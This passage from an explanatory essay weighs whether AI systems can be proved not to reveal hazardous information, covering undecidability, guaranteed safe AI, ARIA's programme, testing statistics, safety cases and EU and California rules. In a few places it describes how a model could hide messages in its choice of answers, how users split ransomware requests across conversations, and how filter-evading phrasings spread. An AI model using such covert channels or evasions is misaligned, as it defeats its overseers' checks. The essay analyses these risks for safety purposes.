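Finally, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs without outside input, then within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever, so a checker could in principle run it for that long to find out which. This is impractical even with 300 bits, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Similarly, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens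 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Whether any of them can produce a given answer is decidable, but there are far too many to try.

### Whether finite hardware is a way out

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, which they define as its outputs meeting a given standard. But developers can build systems from operations they have already proved aligned. Melo and colleagues would therefore guarantee alignment through a system's architecture, and would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

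In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem concerns first-order logic statements about finite structures, such as a network of 50 linked computers. A program can check whether a statement is true of one finite structure by going through its elements. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure, so none can decide whether a given statement is one of them.

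His proof also relies on programs that may never finish. For any program M, a logician can write a statement describing a table that records a complete run of M. Each row shows the contents of memory at one step, each row follows from the one before by M's rules, and M stops in the last row. If M finishes, the table is finite, so some finite structure makes the statement true. If M runs forever, no finite structure does, so the statement's negation is true of all of them. An algorithm that listed everything true of all finite structures would eventually list that negation if M runs forever. Running M alongside this algorithm would therefore determine whether M stops, a problem Turing proved no algorithm can solve for every program.

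Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI that rewrites its own code could end up in any finite configuration, so a guarantee has to cover them all. Even one configuration may take too long to check. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to go through. The paper also uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

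This refutes the idea that finite hardware makes a universal checker possible, but it is a much weaker objection to Melo and colleagues' main proposal, which is to prove things about particular systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying one fixed, finite system is decidable. A developer can also limit the system to a stated amount of memory, which leaves a finite number of configurations. And Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, doesn't rule out proving particular statements, even ones about every finite structure. For example, we can prove that any finite group of people, all of different heights, has a tallest member.

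The conclusion about lasting certificates is also too strong. The proof about the institute's gate would still hold if the model retrained itself every night, as long as it could not alter the gate. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting how a system may modify itself can put it outside the theorem's scope, though the restriction also prevents some self-improvement.

Undecidability is therefore the weakest of the three arguments and the least relevant to most hazardous information. A paragraph about how a virus evades immunity is not a program, and it is hard to judge because one has to work out what it means and what someone could do with it.

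### Proving something about a stand-in

Nobody has written a mathematical condition that is true of all hazardous answers and no others. Any proof that a system gives no hazardous answers must therefore use a substitute condition.

The stand-in might be a classifier's score, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8. A proof that the system releases no answer scoring above that threshold takes one line, but it doesn't cover hazardous answers that the classifier scores too low.

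Someone may find a better condition. Haider cites the anti-codifiability thesis, the view in moral philosophy that no set of rules can fully capture right and wrong. The thesis applies to part of the problem, because people have to decide which harms count and how much risk is worth taking. The rest of the problem depends on facts about the attacker, which no definition can supply.

A better reply is that the stand-in doesn't have to match the hazardous answers exactly. Let H be the set of hazardous answers and H′ the set that the specification forbids. If H′ contains everything in H, a system that provably gives no answer in H′ gives no hazardous answer. For example, a specification that forbids everything except legal chess moves forbids every hazardous answer about virology, provided nobody has agreed on a code that uses chess moves.

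Enlarging H′ makes it easier to be confident that it covers H, but reduces what the system can do. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can establish that H′ covers H for a system that still answers questions about biology. Because H has no formal definition, experts have to judge this rather than prove it formally, and they may disagree or overlook something.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

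In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which specifies the effects of an AI system's outputs instead of their content. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right

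For hazardous information, the specification could limit uplift, defined here as p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the probability of a disaster with the system's answer and p₀ is the probability without it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on these methods, describes specifications of this form, which limit the increase in the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Uplift is much closer to what people mean by "hazardous" than a classifier's score is. But to calculate p₁, the world model would have to predict who will read an answer and what they will do with it.

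Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that any such proof would be about a simplified representation of the world. For example, some supporters of formal verification hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. He also points to the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that the landing software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely.

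Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, made related objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that even an AI model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also argued that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He compared demanding provably safe DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does. He would prefer researchers to identify specific threats and study those directly.

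*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the original proposal's co-authors, answers both critics. The post accepts that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but argues that the model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting its exact value. The guarantee can also limit the probability of failure, to 1 percent for example, rather than rule it out.

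The post suggests a test that doesn't require simulating a human body: check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, so its H′ is deliberately larger than H.

This answers Dickson's claim about simulating whole bodies well. It is less effective against Hatfield-Dodds, because biologists would still have to show that their list of surface proteins is complete and that the predicted interactions are accurate. The condition "cannot infect a human" also leaves out other harms, such as a disease that destroys wheat.

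The two sides disagree less about language models. The post says guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is "such an open domain" that formally specifying safety seems intractable. It recommends the approach for problems that scientists understand well, such as controlling electricity grids and supply chains.

One idea in the post does apply to keeping a system silent. A model could hide a message in its choice between several acceptable answers. If the verifier proves that an answer is correct and that no other answer would be, the model can choose only whether to give it, which conveys at most one bit. With eight acceptable answers and the option of declining, it can convey at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Establishing this limit doesn't require understanding the weights. The limit works well for a question such as "What are the prime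 factors of this number, in ascending order?" but not for a request to explain how vaccines work, which has far too many acceptable answers. It also gives no protection when the one correct answer is hazardous.

### What ARIA's programme now tries to verify

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has committed £59 million to this work, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. In early 2024, ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

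ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to verification tools. It also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications because it concluded that events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available.

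Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity as the area still open to funding applications. One project Dalrymple had in mind was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

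After these changes, the programme mostly uses AI to prove things about other software, for which engineers can write specifications. It is not trying to prove what a chatbot knows or will reveal. ARIA made the changes because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement between countries, so they don't show that gatekeepers can't work.

### When the system or its users change

Even a correct proof about a suitable specification can stop applying. The argument from openness runs as follows:

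1. A proof covers a system as someone described it, with particular documents, tools and users.
2. Operators add documents and connect tools, and new users arrive who know different things.
3. Any of these additions can put hazardous information within reach that was out of reach before.

Suppose an engineer deletes B from the earlier knowledge base, and a program proves that S no longer follows. Despite that proof, a user can still derive S if an employee later adds a document that contains B, or if the user already knows B.

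Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. A user who knows how such programs fit together could ask for each function in a separate conversation, each harmless on its own, and then combine them. A proof that no single answer contains ransomware would still hold, even though the user had assembled ransomware from the answers.

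Software can recheck a small knowledge base after every change, testing each new document and refusing any that would make S derivable. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system must then either wait for each result or run unchecked in the meantime. If a check takes six hours and a document arrives every hour, the checker falls further and further behind. An assistant that searches the web may read several new pages while answering one question.

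Another response is to limit how long the guarantee has to last. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests approving a system for a fixed period, then verifying it again or shutting it down. It also describes pairing an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier then only has to prove that the advanced controller never puts the system in a state the backup can't recover from. This works for an electricity grid, where a backup can restore the right voltage, but not for hazardous knowledge, because a backup can't make a user forget an answer.

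The most successful response is to prove a property that doesn't depend on the parts that change. Noninterference between the institute's two stores, for example, holds regardless of which documents the hazardous store contains or what the users know. But noninterference is a claim about where data can flow. The third premise is very hard to deny for claims about what people can learn, so openness is the strongest of the three arguments.

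### What a clean test result allows

Where developers can't prove a claim, they test it. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests, and testers try n requests chosen independently and at random. The chance that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This drops below 5 percent once p is more than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If testers see no failures in 300,000 trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests would still fail 10,000 times. To bring the limit down to 1 in a billion, they would need three billion trials without a failure.

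The limit is also an average over all the requests. If only 1 in 1,000 of the test requests concerned virology, the testers tried 300 of those. Finding no failures in those 300 still allows a failure rate as high as 1 in 100 for virology.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Cunningham and colleagues found one high-risk flaw in about 198,000 attempts, which puts the limit on the true rate at about 24 per million. This figure is a rough guide because attackers learn from their earlier attempts, so the trials were not independent.

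Random trials reveal very little about how a filter will perform against users who search for failures. Suppose that 1 request in 10 million uses a phrasing that gets past the filter. A random test of 300,000 requests has about a 97 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it every time and publish it, and the failure rate may be close to 100 percent for anyone who copies it. This is why companies pay people to attack their systems.

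Gumbau Mezquita constructs an extreme case, a series of systems that each pass every question in the current test but fail the next question added. Testers who add a question each time never find a failure. This shows that a perfect score on a growing test is logically compatible with a system that is always unsafe, though Gumbau Mezquita doesn't suggest that this is likely to happen by accident. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited sample of behaviour. This is true of testers, but a verifier that reads the program can cover infinitely many inputs with one short proof.

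### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must make the argument, and a regulator examines it.

A safety case can combine proofs with weaker kinds of evidence. For the research institute's assistant, the main claims might be:

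- Uncleared users cannot get anything from the restricted store. A proof about the gate supports this.
- The model knows little hazardous virology without that store. The evidence is the filtering records and tests of the model, including after fine-tuning.
- The institute will detect most people who try to get past its classifier before they succeed. The evidence comes from paid attackers and from monitoring.
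- Nobody can steal the weights. The evidence is a security audit.

If the assistant is safe only when all four claims are true, and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, they can be only about 81 percent sure that it is safe, assuming their doubts are independent. If the proof made them certain of the first claim, their confidence would rise to only about 86 percent. Formal verification is most valuable in a safety case when it supports the claim most in doubt, which here is more likely to be the second or third.

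Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks hard about it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated a long record without this kind of accident as proof that the aircraft was safe.

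### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show that they comply. The code covers risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code's safety chapter must explain in detail to the EU's AI Office, much as in a safety case, why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margin.

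Companies following the code also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would no longer hold. This is a sensible response to the problem of openness, because a company could state, for example, that its argument fails if customers can connect the model to a database of viral genomes. Safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company distributes the model. The code does not require a formal proof or set a maximum failure rate, and companies define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

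California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model could create such a risk by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

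The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion reflects the idea of counterfactual harm, but it could be hard to apply. A court might have to decide whether one clear answer from a model is substantially similar to 30 papers that together contain the same facts.

A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. To impose one, a court has to establish what the company promised and what it did, which is far easier than establishing what knowledge a model contains.
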